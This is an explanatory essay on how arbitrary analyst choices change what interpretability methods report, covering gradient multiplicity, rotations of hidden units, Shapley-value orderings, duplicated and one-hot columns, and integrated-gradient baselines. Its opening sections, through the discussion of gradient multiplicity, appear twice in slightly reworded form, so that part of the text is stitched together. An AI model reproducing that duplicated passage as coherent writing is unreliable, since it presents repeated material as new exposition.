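# How arbitrary representational choices change what interpretability methods report

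## What it means for an explanation to depend on an arbitrary choice

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A typical finding might be that one word in a prompt drove the answer, or that a certain pattern of numbers inside the network represents French text. To get such a finding, an analyst has to choose many details that seem unrelated to the network, such as the order in which to list the inputs or the seed for a random number generator. Changing one of these details sometimes changes the finding, and whether that discredits the finding depends on the kind of detail.

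### Networks and the reports about them

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is made up of input features, such as the pixels of an image, the tokens (word pieces) of a text or the columns of a table. The network computes a list of numbers from the input, then another list from that one, and so on until it produces an output. The list at one internal site for one input is called an activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. The weights are then held fixed, and the network defines an output function f, which gives an output f(x) for every input x.

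Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a running vector, the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the encoded input plus everything the layers so far have added, which is why researchers can speak of one component's contribution.

Feature attribution methods divide a model's output on one input among the features of that input, often using gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that these methods show which inputs matter to a prediction but not how the network processes them.

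Other methods look for concepts inside the network. Barez and colleagues take a concept to be a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. In practice the analyst usually looks for a direction in the space of activations: the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts some property from activations, yields one such direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields thousands at once. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An entry in the dictionary is a latent, and the number of entries is the dictionary size. (The literature calls latents "features" too, which is confusing next to input features.)

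Circuit analysis is used to identify a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that the analyst claims carries out a given behaviour. Analysts usually test this claim by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, with an average or with its value on another input, and checking whether the behaviour persists.

### Training fixes outputs, not internals

All of these methods use something that training doesn't directly control. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas writes that researchers train models to reduce error on outputs, then use gradients and activations to explain behaviour, even though models with the same behaviour can have different gradients and activations. Srinivas calls this multiplicity and describes two forms of it.

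Gradient multiplicity occurs when two models agree on infinitely many individual predictions but have very different gradients. For example, let f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x − sin(2πx)/π. At every whole number the sine is zero, so the two functions give the same output, but the slope of f₁ is +1 and the slope of f₂ is −1. If all the data are whole numbers, checking predictions can't distinguish the two functions, but a gradient method will show that raising x raises the output of f₁ and lowers the output of f₂. A reader's comment under Srinivas's essay argues, I think rightly in substance, that the models that matter are those that agree nearly everywhere of interest and differ only where realistic inputs never fall.

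## What it means for an explanation to depend on an arbitrary choice

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A typical finding is that one word in a prompt drove the answer, or that a certain pattern of internal numbers stands for French text. To get such a finding, an analyst must choose many details that seem unrelated to the network, such as the order in which to list the inputs or the random seed. Changing one of these details sometimes changes the finding. Whether that discredits the original finding depends on what kind of detail the analyst changed.

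### Networks and the reports about them

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is made up of input features, such as the pixels of an image, the tokens (word pieces) of a text or the columns of a table. The network computes a list of numbers from the input, then another list from that one, and so on until it reaches an output. The list at one internal site for one input is called an activation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the training examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network is an output function f that gives an output f(x) for every input x.

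Most current language models are transformers, in which every layer reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the encoded input plus everything the layers so far have added, so researchers can talk about one component's contribution.

Feature attribution methods divide a network's output on one input among the input features, often using gradients, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, point out that such methods show which inputs matter to a prediction but not how the network processes them.

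Other methods look for concepts inside the network. Barez and colleagues take a concept to be a reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. In practice the analyst usually looks for a direction in the space of activations: the further an activation lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. A probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts some property from activations, yields one such direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can yield thousands at once. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An entry in the dictionary is a latent, and the number of entries is the dictionary size. (The literature often calls latents "features" too, which is confusing next to input features.)

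Circuit analysis attributes a given behaviour to a subset of a network's components and connections, called a circuit. The usual test is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or its value on another input to see what changes.

### Training fixes outputs, not internals

These methods rely on quantities that training never directly controlled. Srinivas writes in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* that researchers train models to reduce error on outputs, then use gradients and activations to explain behaviour, even though the same behaviour can occur with different gradients and activations. Srinivas calls this multiplicity and describes two forms of it.

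Gradient multiplicity means that two models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients. Take f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x − sin(2πx)/π. The sine is zero at every whole number, so the two functions give the same output there, but their slopes are +1 and −1. If all the data are whole numbers, comparing predictions can't distinguish the functions, while a gradient method will show that raising x raises the output of f₁ and lowers the output of f₂. A reader's comment under Srinivas's essay narrows the concern to models that agree on nearly all inputs of interest and differ only where realistic inputs never fall.

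Feature multiplicity goes further, because the output function is the same on every possible input. An invertible transformation can drastically change a network's activations without changing its outputs, as long as later layers undo it. The standard replies are that some sites have a privileged basis (a coordinate system that the architecture or training favours over its rotations) and that networks tend to represent concepts as straight directions. Srinivas accepts both as important observations but regards them as accidental structure, too fragile to build a science on. Srinivas would rather train models under constraints, such as smoothness, that make their internals less arbitrary.

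### Invariance and equivariance

Suppose one town is 50 miles away and another is 70 kilometres away. The larger number is 70, but the longer distance is the 50 miles, which come to about 80 kilometres. "The larger number" depends on the units in which someone happened to write the distances. "The farther town" does not, since it comes out the same after any conversion. A quantity T is invariant under a transformation g if applying g beforehand makes no difference:

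T(g·z) = T(z)

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) gives about the simplest mathematical case, the absolute value, which ignores a change of sign: |−z| = |z|.

The figure 50 itself does change when miles become kilometres, but in a predictable way: it grows by the factor 1.609, exactly as the units require. Such a quantity is equivariant, which means that transforming first and measuring afterwards gives the same result as measuring first and transforming afterwards:

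T(g·z) = g·T(z)

Some explanations should be invariant and others equivariant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) uses the example of a network that classifies heartbeat recordings and gives the same diagnosis when a recording is shifted in time. A list of the training examples that most influenced the diagnosis should be invariant, so it should stay the same after the shift. A map that highlights the important stretch of the recording should be equivariant, so it should move with the recording, because otherwise it would highlight the wrong part.

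An analyst has to decide which transformations count as mere changes of description. These transformations make up the symmetry group, called a "group" because any two of them in succession make another and each has an inverse. A large group leaves few quantities invariant, but with a small one, accidents of the coordinate system can be mistaken for facts about the network. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) build a formal specification of claims about representations around this trade-off in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*.

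### Changes of description

Some choices don't change the function a network computes. The simplest is how its hidden units are labelled. Swapping hidden units 12 and 57, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A finding about unit 12 should now be about unit 57, and the relabelling is harmless if the interpretability method reports it that way.

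Rotation is a less obvious example. Suppose a hidden activation is h = (3, 4) and the next step adds its two coordinates, using weights (1, 1), to get 7. We can rotate the hidden space so that this activation becomes (5, 0) and apply the same rotation to the weights, which become (1.4, −0.2). The result is still 1.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 0 = 7, and the results for all other activations are unchanged too. But both hidden units are active in the old coordinates, and only the first is active in the new ones. The report "this input activates two units" therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. The activation's length does not, since it is 5 in both.

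This is a function-preserving reparameterization, a change to the weights that alters hidden activations but leaves the output the same on every input. The architecture limits which of these changes are possible. If the network applies the same nonlinear function to each hidden coordinate separately, the next layer's weights can no longer compensate for a general rotation of the coordinates, although they can still compensate for reordering them.

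Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, turns the idea into a criterion. If the rows of a matrix X are the activations for a set of tokens, a statistic T that is supposed to describe the model's function must satisfy T(XR) = T(X) for every permitted rotation matrix R. The model's input and output are the same in both cases, so any difference in T can only come from the coordinates. If T fails this test, the analyst has to change either the statistic or the claim made with it.

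The clause "supposed to describe the model's function" limits when Karasan's requirement applies. It applies when someone presents a result as a property of the function, or of the text the model is reading, rather than of one set of hidden coordinates. An engineer who wants to delete unit 12 from a particular weight file has good reason to care about unit 12, even though a rotated version of the model computes the same function.

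Attributions to the input are exposed to the same problem, though they seem to avoid hidden coordinates altogether. A classifier usually computes one raw score per class, a logit, and converts the logits fᵢ into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g(x) to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability stays the same on every input. But the gradient of each logit gains the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function. A map of important pixels computed from a single logit can therefore take almost any form while the classifier's predictions stay the same. Gradients of the training loss do not change, because the loss depends on the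 logits only through the probabilities. The argument proves that logit gradients can be arbitrary in this way, not that ordinary training makes them so. In fact, Srinivas and Fleuret start from the puzzle that logit gradients in standard models look orderly.

### Choices that set the question

A baseline is the reference input, or set of inputs, that represents a feature being absent. Suppose a credit model's score is twice the applicant's income in thousands, and an applicant earns 50 thousand. Income adds 100 points to the score compared with an applicant who earns nothing, adds 20 compared with an average applicant who earns 40 thousand, and subtracts 20 compared with a typical successful applicant who earns 60 thousand. The choice of baseline changes even the sign of income's contribution, but all three figures are correct because they are answers to different questions about why the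 score is what it is.

Demanding that an explanation stay the same under every baseline would be a mistake, because changing the baseline changes what causal inference calls the estimand. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines the estimand as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. The analyst should name the estimand and have a reason for choosing it.

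*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this to interpretability in general. It argues that an analyst must choose which queries about the network the explanation should answer, what form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors. No combination of these choices is correct for every purpose, but once they are fixed, finding the best explanation is an objective problem of inference. This seems the right answer to the complaint that explanations are arbitrary because they depend on the analyst's interests, since the distance to a town also depends on a starting point and is not arbitrary.

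The mistake is to compute the answer to one question and publish it as the answer to another. Joshi and colleagues give the example of probes. A successful probe shows that a concept can be decoded from the activations. Whether altering the concept would change the output is a separate estimand, and estimating it requires an intervention.

### Choices inside an estimate

Once the question is fixed, the analyst still needs an estimator, which is a procedure for approximating the answer. Most estimators contain settings that nobody regards as part of the question. The clearest example is the random seed, which determines the random events in a run, such as the starting weights of an SAE or the order of its training data. If a different seed gives a different report, there are two possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

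An interpretability method's reports can vary between runs for two reasons. The first is ordinary uncertainty. Two opinion polls of a thousand people each will differ by a few points, and a larger poll, or the average of many polls, comes closer to the true figure. The second is that the evidence fits more than one answer. A program that looks for a number whose square is 9 may return 3 from one random starting point and −3 from another. More computing time will not rule out either answer, and averaging the runs gives roughly 0, which is not a solution. Repeating a run with new seeds therefore shows that reports vary, but averaging them makes sense only when the variation is noise around a single answer.

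Statisticians call an answer identifiable if the available observations and assumptions determine it uniquely. Often they determine it only up to some stated transformation. For example, the equation x² = 9 identifies x up to its sign, and it identifies |x| completely. Joshi and colleagues express this through equivalence classes, which are sets of hypotheses that no permitted interaction with the model can distinguish. The evidence can establish the class, but not which member of it is true. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether the criteria used in circuit analysis and related methods guarantee a unique explanation for a fixed behaviour.

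*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a small network whose explanation can depend on an arbitrary choice. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the network returns X. If either unit is set to zero, the other still produces the right output. Three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) therefore reproduce the behaviour perfectly. A preference for small circuits rules out the last but leaves a tie between A and B. Exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. A search program will report one or the other, depending perhaps on which it examined first.

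Testing how the network responds to interventions breaks the tie. Setting A to 1 while the input is 0 makes the network output 1. The circuit with B alone ignores A and predicts 0, so it fails. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with A alone, and only the circuit with both units passes both tests. Identifiability therefore depends on both the network and the question asked about it. It is easy to see which intervention separates the candidates in this example, but nobody knows in advance which one will do so in a large network, where backup pathways may operate on only some inputs. Until someone finds the right intervention, an accurate report includes every circuit that fits.

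Dictionary size is harder to classify than a random seed because its role depends on what the analyst claims. If the analyst treats size as a level of detail, like the scale of a map, it is part of the question, and different sizes should give different latents. But if the analyst claims to have found the concepts that the network really uses, size is a setting of the estimator, and a list of concepts that changes with it counts against the claim.

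## The order and encoding of input features

Dividing a model's output among its input features is easy if the amount each feature adds doesn't depend on the values of the others. But in most models it does, so an attribution method needs a rule for dividing the features' joint effects. The common rules give results that depend on the order in which the analyst takes the features, the number of columns they occupy in the data, or both.

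### Switching features one at a time

Sequential attribution starts from a baseline in which every feature counts as absent. The analyst switches the features to their actual values one at a time and credits each feature with the resulting change in output. Banks use this procedure to explain why two forecasts of credit losses differ, as Mei and Lin (2026) describe in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. An analyst begins with the inputs to the first forecast, swaps in the newer loan portfolio and reruns the system, then swaps in the newer economic scenario, and so on. Each step starts where the last one ended, so the credits always add up to the total difference.

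Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ and go from (0, 0), where the output is 0, to (1, 1), where it is 1. Switching x₁ first leads to (1, 0). The output is still 0, so x₁ gets no credit, and x₂ gets 1 at the next step. If x₂ goes first, x₁ gets 1 instead. Whichever feature the analyst switches last gets all the credit. Both divisions add up to 1, so checking the total doesn't help anyone choose between them. (Analysts who look for a circuit by removing a network's components one at a time run into similar order effects.)

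The opposite happens when either feature would be enough. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021), which is about dividing investment results among the parts of a trading strategy, gives an example in which the output is 1 if at least one of two features is on. Sequential attribution then gives all the credit to the feature that is switched on first. Two other rules in the paper need no order. One switches on each feature alone, starting from the baseline, and credits each with 1, for a total of 2. The other switches off each feature alone, starting from the actual input, and credits each with 0. The output rose by 1, so both totals are wrong, while sequential attribution gets the total right.

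A break-down plot shows one sequential attribution, with a bar for each step. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) draw two such plots for a single prediction. Their model estimates a Titanic passenger's chance of survival from age, sex and ticket class, and gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance. In both plots, sex comes first and lowers his chance by 19 percentage points. If ticket class comes second, it lowers the chance by another 6.6 points, and age then raises it by 81.2. If age comes second, it raises the chance by 26.6 points, and ticket class then raises it by 48.

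So second class counts slightly against the boy in one plot and strongly for him in the other, although the model and the boy are the same. The first bar compares males in second class with males in general, while the second compares a small boy in second class with small boys in general, most of whom travelled third class. Each bar is correct for its own comparison, but a reader who sees only one plot will probably take it as the effect of second class regardless of the comparison.

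Gosiewska and Biecek suggest drawing many random orders and showing how much each feature's contribution varies between them. They call this variation uncertainty. It indicates that features interact, and it would be zero for an additive model. Unlike sampling error, it doesn't go away when more orders are drawn. They also suggest leaving the joint effect undivided and giving the combination of age and ticket class its own bar.

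### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members, deals with order by using all of them. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest are absent. For an order π of the n features, let P be the set of features that come before feature i. The Shapley value of feature i is

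φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The bracket is the credit that feature i gets in one sequential attribution, and the sum runs over all n! orders. Many orders put the same set S before feature i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before it and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, so one can also write the formula as a sum over sets that don't contain i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

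The features in x₁·x₂ can be taken in two orders. Each feature gets 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so its Shapley value, the average, is 1/2. Both features also get 1/2 in the example where either one is enough. Averaging removes the dependence on order, but it also hides whether both features were needed or either would have been enough, which the two sequential attributions together would have shown. For the boy on the Titanic, SHAP, the most widely used software for computing Shapley values of model predictions, assigns 41 points to age, 24 to ticket class and −9 to sex.

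The usual argument for this average is a uniqueness theorem, which shows that only the Shapley value meets four requirements. The credits must add up to the total change (efficiency). The credits for a weighted sum of two models must be the same weighted sum of their credits (linearity). A feature that never changes the output must get no credit (nullity), and two features that always contribute equally must get equal credit (symmetry).

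The symmetry requirement forces every order to count equally. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recounts a theorem by Robert Weber that replaces symmetry with monotonicity, which requires that no feature get negative credit when adding features never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy monotonicity and the other three requirements are exactly the random-order values. Each one averages sequential attributions, weighted by some probability distribution over orders. The uniform distribution gives the Shapley value, and putting all the probability on one order gives a break-down plot.

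Uniform weighting is therefore a choice as well. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that the four requirements make sense for sharing earnings but give little reason to prefer uniform weights for explaining a model. They would keep only efficiency, because it ties the credits to the quantity under study. Every distribution over orders satisfies efficiency. In their view, an attribution summarises the 2ⁿ values of v in n numbers, and the definition of v matters more than the weights used in the summary.

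In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object to the averaging itself. Each step in each order is a contrast between two situations, and people who ask for an explanation usually care about particular contrasts, so it isn't clear that the average of all possible contrasts answers any question they would ask. An analyst with no reason to prefer one order can reasonably weight them all equally, but this supports the average only as a neutral default. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want studies to publish the assumptions with each ranking or heatmap.

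### Choosing the order on purpose

Sometimes there is a reason to prefer certain orders. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) proposed *Asymmetric Shapley values* for cases where the analyst knows that some features cause others. The formula is the same except that a weight w(π) replaces 1/n!:

φᵢ = Σ_π w(π) [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The weights add up to 1. In the main version, every order that puts an effect before its known cause gets zero weight, and the remaining orders share the weight equally.

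Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as marital status, education and occupation. With uniform weights, sex had a fairly small value. With the causal weights it had the largest of all, and accounted for about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. (The model was right 85% of the time, and 76% of people were in the larger class, so there wasn't much accuracy to share out.)

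The jump occurs because v(S) here is the model's expected output given the features in S. Once someone's sex is known, expectations about their marital status, occupation and working hours change too, so a feature that comes early gets credit for everything it reveals about later ones. This depends on the definition of v. In the x₁·x₂ example, where switching on one feature reveals nothing about the other, putting the cause first would give it no credit.

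Both values for sex are correct. With the causal weights, the value measures how much sex predicts before anything it influences is known, which is a sensible quantity to examine when checking for discrimination. Frye and colleagues also describe the reverse weighting, which puts effects before causes and so favours immediate causes over remote ones. The choice of weighting determines what the attribution measures, much as the choice of baseline does. But the result is only as reliable as the causal knowledge used to choose the weights. If the analyst can rank every feature, only one order remains, and the method reduces to sequential attribution.

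Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a serious limitation. *cc-Shapley* (2026) more specifically criticizes how asymmetric values treat a feature connected to the outcome through an intermediate variable. That variable affects the feature's value differently depending on whether the feature causes the outcome or results from it, so values from the two cases don't mean the same thing.

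An analyst who is unsure of the causal order can at least try more than one. Molnár, Sidló and colleagues (2026), in *Paris as a 15-Minute City*, tried two with a model that predicts car use on short, slow trips in the Paris region. One order put income, occupation, sex and age before car ownership, bicycle ownership, trip purpose and public transport subscriptions, and the other reversed this. The value for car ownership changed the most, while the value for bicycle ownership hardly changed. The finding about bicycles therefore holds under both orders, although a third might change it.

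Restricting the orders can also save computation. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) identifies cases where computing ordinary Shapley values is intractable but computing asymmetric ones is not. The asymmetric values are still not approximations of the ordinary ones, because they measure something different.

### Recording one fact in two columns

Averaging over all orders makes it irrelevant how the analyst lists the features, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as one feature. Suppose someone records x₂ twice, in identical columns x₂a and x₂b, and the model multiplies all three columns:

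f = x₁·x₂a·x₂b

All the values are 0 or 1 and the two copies always agree, so the output doesn't change on any input that can occur. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) calls a function like this a pure interaction, meaning that its output is zero unless every feature in some set is present. When the columns are added one at a time, the last one added therefore gets all the credit. Three columns can be added in six orders, and each column comes last in two of them, so each gets 1/3 of the credit.

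| Encoding | x₁ | x₂ columns | Sum over x₂ columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One column for x₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two identical columns | 1/3 | 1/3 each | 2/3 |

The value of x₁ has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, even though x₁, the facts and the prediction have not changed. Nine copies of x₂ would reduce it to 1/10. Adding up the copies' values doesn't correct this, because they total 2/3, while x₂ alone had 1/2.

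This calculation switches the copies separately, so it uses impossible inputs in which one copy is 1 and the other is 0. Kumar and colleagues work through the algebra for the alternative, in which knowing one copy reveals the other. In our example, the output would then reach 1 as soon as x₁ and either copy were present. x₁ would get the credit in the four of six orders where at least one copy comes before it, so its value would rise to 2/3, and each copy would get 1/6. Duplicating a column can therefore lower or raise x₁'s value, depending on how the method fills in absent features.

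Near-duplicate columns are common in data sets. *What makes you unique?* (2021), which uses Shapley values to measure how much each variable helps to single out a person in a data set, mentions email addresses and mobile numbers, which match almost one to one. It also shows that adding an exact copy of a variable changes the Shapley values of both the original and the other variables. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of what is effectively the same model, where a protected characteristic has a perfect but innocuous-looking proxy. One audit counts the proxy as a separate feature and the other doesn't, so they will report different figures for the protected characteristic.

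Other changes of encoding are harmless. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) proposes requiring that a temperature get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove more generally that every Shapley value stays the same if one recodes each variable separately with a smooth, invertible function and rewrites the model to match. Training a new model on the recoded data, instead of rewriting the old one, will usually produce a different function with different attributions.

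Changing the number of features breaks the invariance, and the very common one-hot encoding does this by replacing a category such as race with one yes-or-no column per possible value. Analysts then often add up the columns' Shapley values to get a value for the category. Amoukou and colleagues show that this sum is generally wrong, because splitting a feature can change its total share of the credit, for example from 1/2 to 2/3. In their test on a model with three numerical variables and one three-valued category, the values changed greatly with the encoding, and their signs often disagreed with those computed without any encoding. The errors could be very large for almost all of 1,000 new observations.

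The remedy is to treat all the columns that encode one variable as a single feature, which enters or leaves as a block. Amoukou and colleagues prove that this recovers the original values for both the categorical variable and the others. In the duplicated-column example, x₁ and the block of two copies each get 1/2. An analyst who also wants a value for each column can use the Owen value, which Mei and Lin describe. It averages only over orders that keep the members of a group together. Four of the six orders keep the two copies adjacent. x₁ comes last in two of these and each copy comes last in one, so x₁ gets 1/2 and the copies get 1/4 each.

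Grouping works if the analyst knows which columns belong together. This is obvious for one-hot columns, but the analyst has to judge whether to group an email address with a phone number, or a protected characteristic with its proxy, based on what the explanation is for. Mei and Lin advise analysts to define the groups before looking at any attributions, which at least prevents them from choosing groups that give the answer they want.

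### Buckets and merged categories

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary data preparation affects explanations in practice. They used two data sets from the 2018 American Community Survey for Virginia. ACS Income has 46,144 people and 8 features, and is used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. ACS Public Coverage has 25,524 people and 16 features, and is used to predict whether someone has public health insurance. They used SHAP to explain the predictions of XGBoost classifiers, which combine many decision trees.

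In one example from ACS Income, Hwang and colleagues changed only how they recorded age, keeping the classifier and SHAP explainer fixed. With exact ages, age was the most important feature for one person's prediction, with a weight of 0.99. When they divided the age range into 12 buckets of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its bucket, the weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped to fifth place, though both explanations still supported the same predicted outcome. In a similar example from Public Coverage, the importance of a 22-year-old's age became negligible. Hwang and colleagues suggest that an exact age can stand out as unusually low even when its bucket looks ordinary.

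Bucketing age discards the differences between ages in the same bucket, whereas duplicating a column leaves the information unchanged. The model receives the median age instead of the person's own, so SHAP is explaining its output for a slightly different person. Some of the fall from 0.99 to 0.37 may therefore reflect a real change in what the model was given. An analyst can check this by comparing the model's raw outputs before and after bucketing. If they differ, the two explanations divide different totals. The practical problem remains, because both lists have a row labelled "age", and someone who sees only the second can't tell that exact age ranked first.

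In their larger tests on age, Hwang and colleagues trained a new classifier for each way of recording it, so the model changed as well as the explanation. With 5 or 10 buckets on ACS Income, the rank of age shifted by as many as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. The average importance of age also grew with the number of buckets, as one would expect if the models differ, because a classifier given age only in a few broad bands can't make much use of it. The 20-place shifts are therefore evidence about the whole process of preparing data, training and explaining, not about SHAP alone.

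A shift of 20 places in a data set with 8 features is possible only if each one-hot column has its own rank. If four race columns have weights of 0.1 each and age has 0.3, age ranks first, but adding up the race columns gives 0.4 and puts race first. Hwang and colleagues add them up to estimate the total effect of race. They note that separate columns can be redundant or confusing. For example, a non-smoker may get credit both for "smoker = yes" being false and for "smoker = no" being true. Adding the columns gives one row per variable, but Amoukou and colleagues showed that the sum doesn't generally equal the value the variable would have had as a single feature.

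The measured importance of race also depended on the choice of categories. When Hwang and colleagues kept one racial group separate, merged all the others and retrained the classifier on ACS Income, the average importance of race fell regardless of which group they kept separate. In Public Coverage, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal by itself and that merging dilutes it. When two groups share a code, an attribution to that code cannot show a difference in how the model treats them. A value near zero therefore means only that the distinction between the merged group and everyone else mattered little. A model given the original categories might still treat White and Black people differently.

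## Baselines and sampling in feature attribution

Besides choosing an order and grouping the columns, the analyst has to choose a value to replace an absent feature, because a network can't run with a pixel missing. The worked examples so far have used 0. Images and text have no obvious value that means "nothing", and the attributions can change a great deal depending on the value the analyst picks.

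### Integrated gradients

The gradient at the input needs no baseline, but it can miss a feature that the output depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function of one feature, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so a gradient method gives x no credit, even though the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

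Their alternative, integrated gradients (IG), collects gradients all the way from a baseline x′ to the input x. The path is a straight line, γ(α) = x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output F changes along this line at the rate

dF/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating from α = 0 to α = 1 turns the left side into F(x) − F(x′). The right side becomes a sum with one term per feature, and that term is the feature's attribution:

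IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions therefore add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in the Shapley literature. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x a credit of 1, which is the whole change in output.

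### Three baselines with the same output

The function f = x₁·x₂ has an output of 2 at the input (2, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the path is (2α, α). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1/2 along the path, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x₁ a credit of 1. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1 over a distance of 1, so x₂ also gets 1. From the baseline (0, 1), only x₁ changes along the path, so it gets all the credit, which is 2, and from (2, 0) all of it goes to x₂.

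| Baseline | Output at baseline | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero, so that one can read the attributions as dividing up the output itself. They add that a good baseline needs more than this, and the table shows why. All three baselines pass the check and satisfy completeness, but they lead to completely different conclusions about which feature mattered.

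For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the natural baseline. Suppose a network recognises a black cat by its fur. The fur pixels are the same in the photograph and the baseline, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0 and they get no credit, however steep the gradient. By completeness, the other pixels share the entire difference in score. A white baseline would let the fur receive credit, but would give none to white snow around the cat. Any baseline value has to come from the range of possible inputs, so it can represent either an absent feature or an ordinary feature that happens to have that value. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) traces this point to earlier work by Marco Ancona and colleagues.

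### Shifting every input by a constant

An early experiment showed how easily a baseline can change without anyone intending it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant m to every input of a network and altered the first layer to compensate. A unit in that layer computes w·x + b from its weights w and bias b. If the new bias is b − w·m, the unit's value doesn't change:

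w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

Everything after the first layer is therefore the same too, including the prediction for every image, and so are the gradients. The two networks have the same weights apart from these biases. An attribution that describes how a network uses the image should also be the same for both.

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on two versions of a network with three layers of 1,024 units that classified handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0. Plain gradients gave identical heatmaps for both, but gradient times input, a common method that multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, gave different ones. For example, if a single unit has weight 3 and a pixel has the value 0.4 in the first encoding, the product is 1.2. The same pixel has the value −0.6 in the second encoding, so the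 product is −1.8.

IG passed when the analyst set the baseline to an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data. It failed when the baseline was an image of zeros, because that image is black in the first encoding and white in the second. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit backwards through the network one layer at a time, also failed, because its rule amounts to using zero as the reference.

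Kindermans and colleagues then used a shift that varied across the image, in the shape of a checkered box. The lowest-pixel rule failed this test as well, and the box appeared in the heatmaps. PatternAttribution, which derives its reference from how the data vary, passed both tests because adding a constant to the data doesn't change how they vary.

I interpret these failures more narrowly than the paper does. If the analyst shifts the baseline along with the input, then (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′, and IG gives the same attributions for any m, including the checkered box. The failures come from specifying the baseline as the number zero instead of as a particular image that must be converted whenever the encoding changes. They are avoidable, but software that defaults to a zero baseline will still produce them after a routine change in preprocessing.

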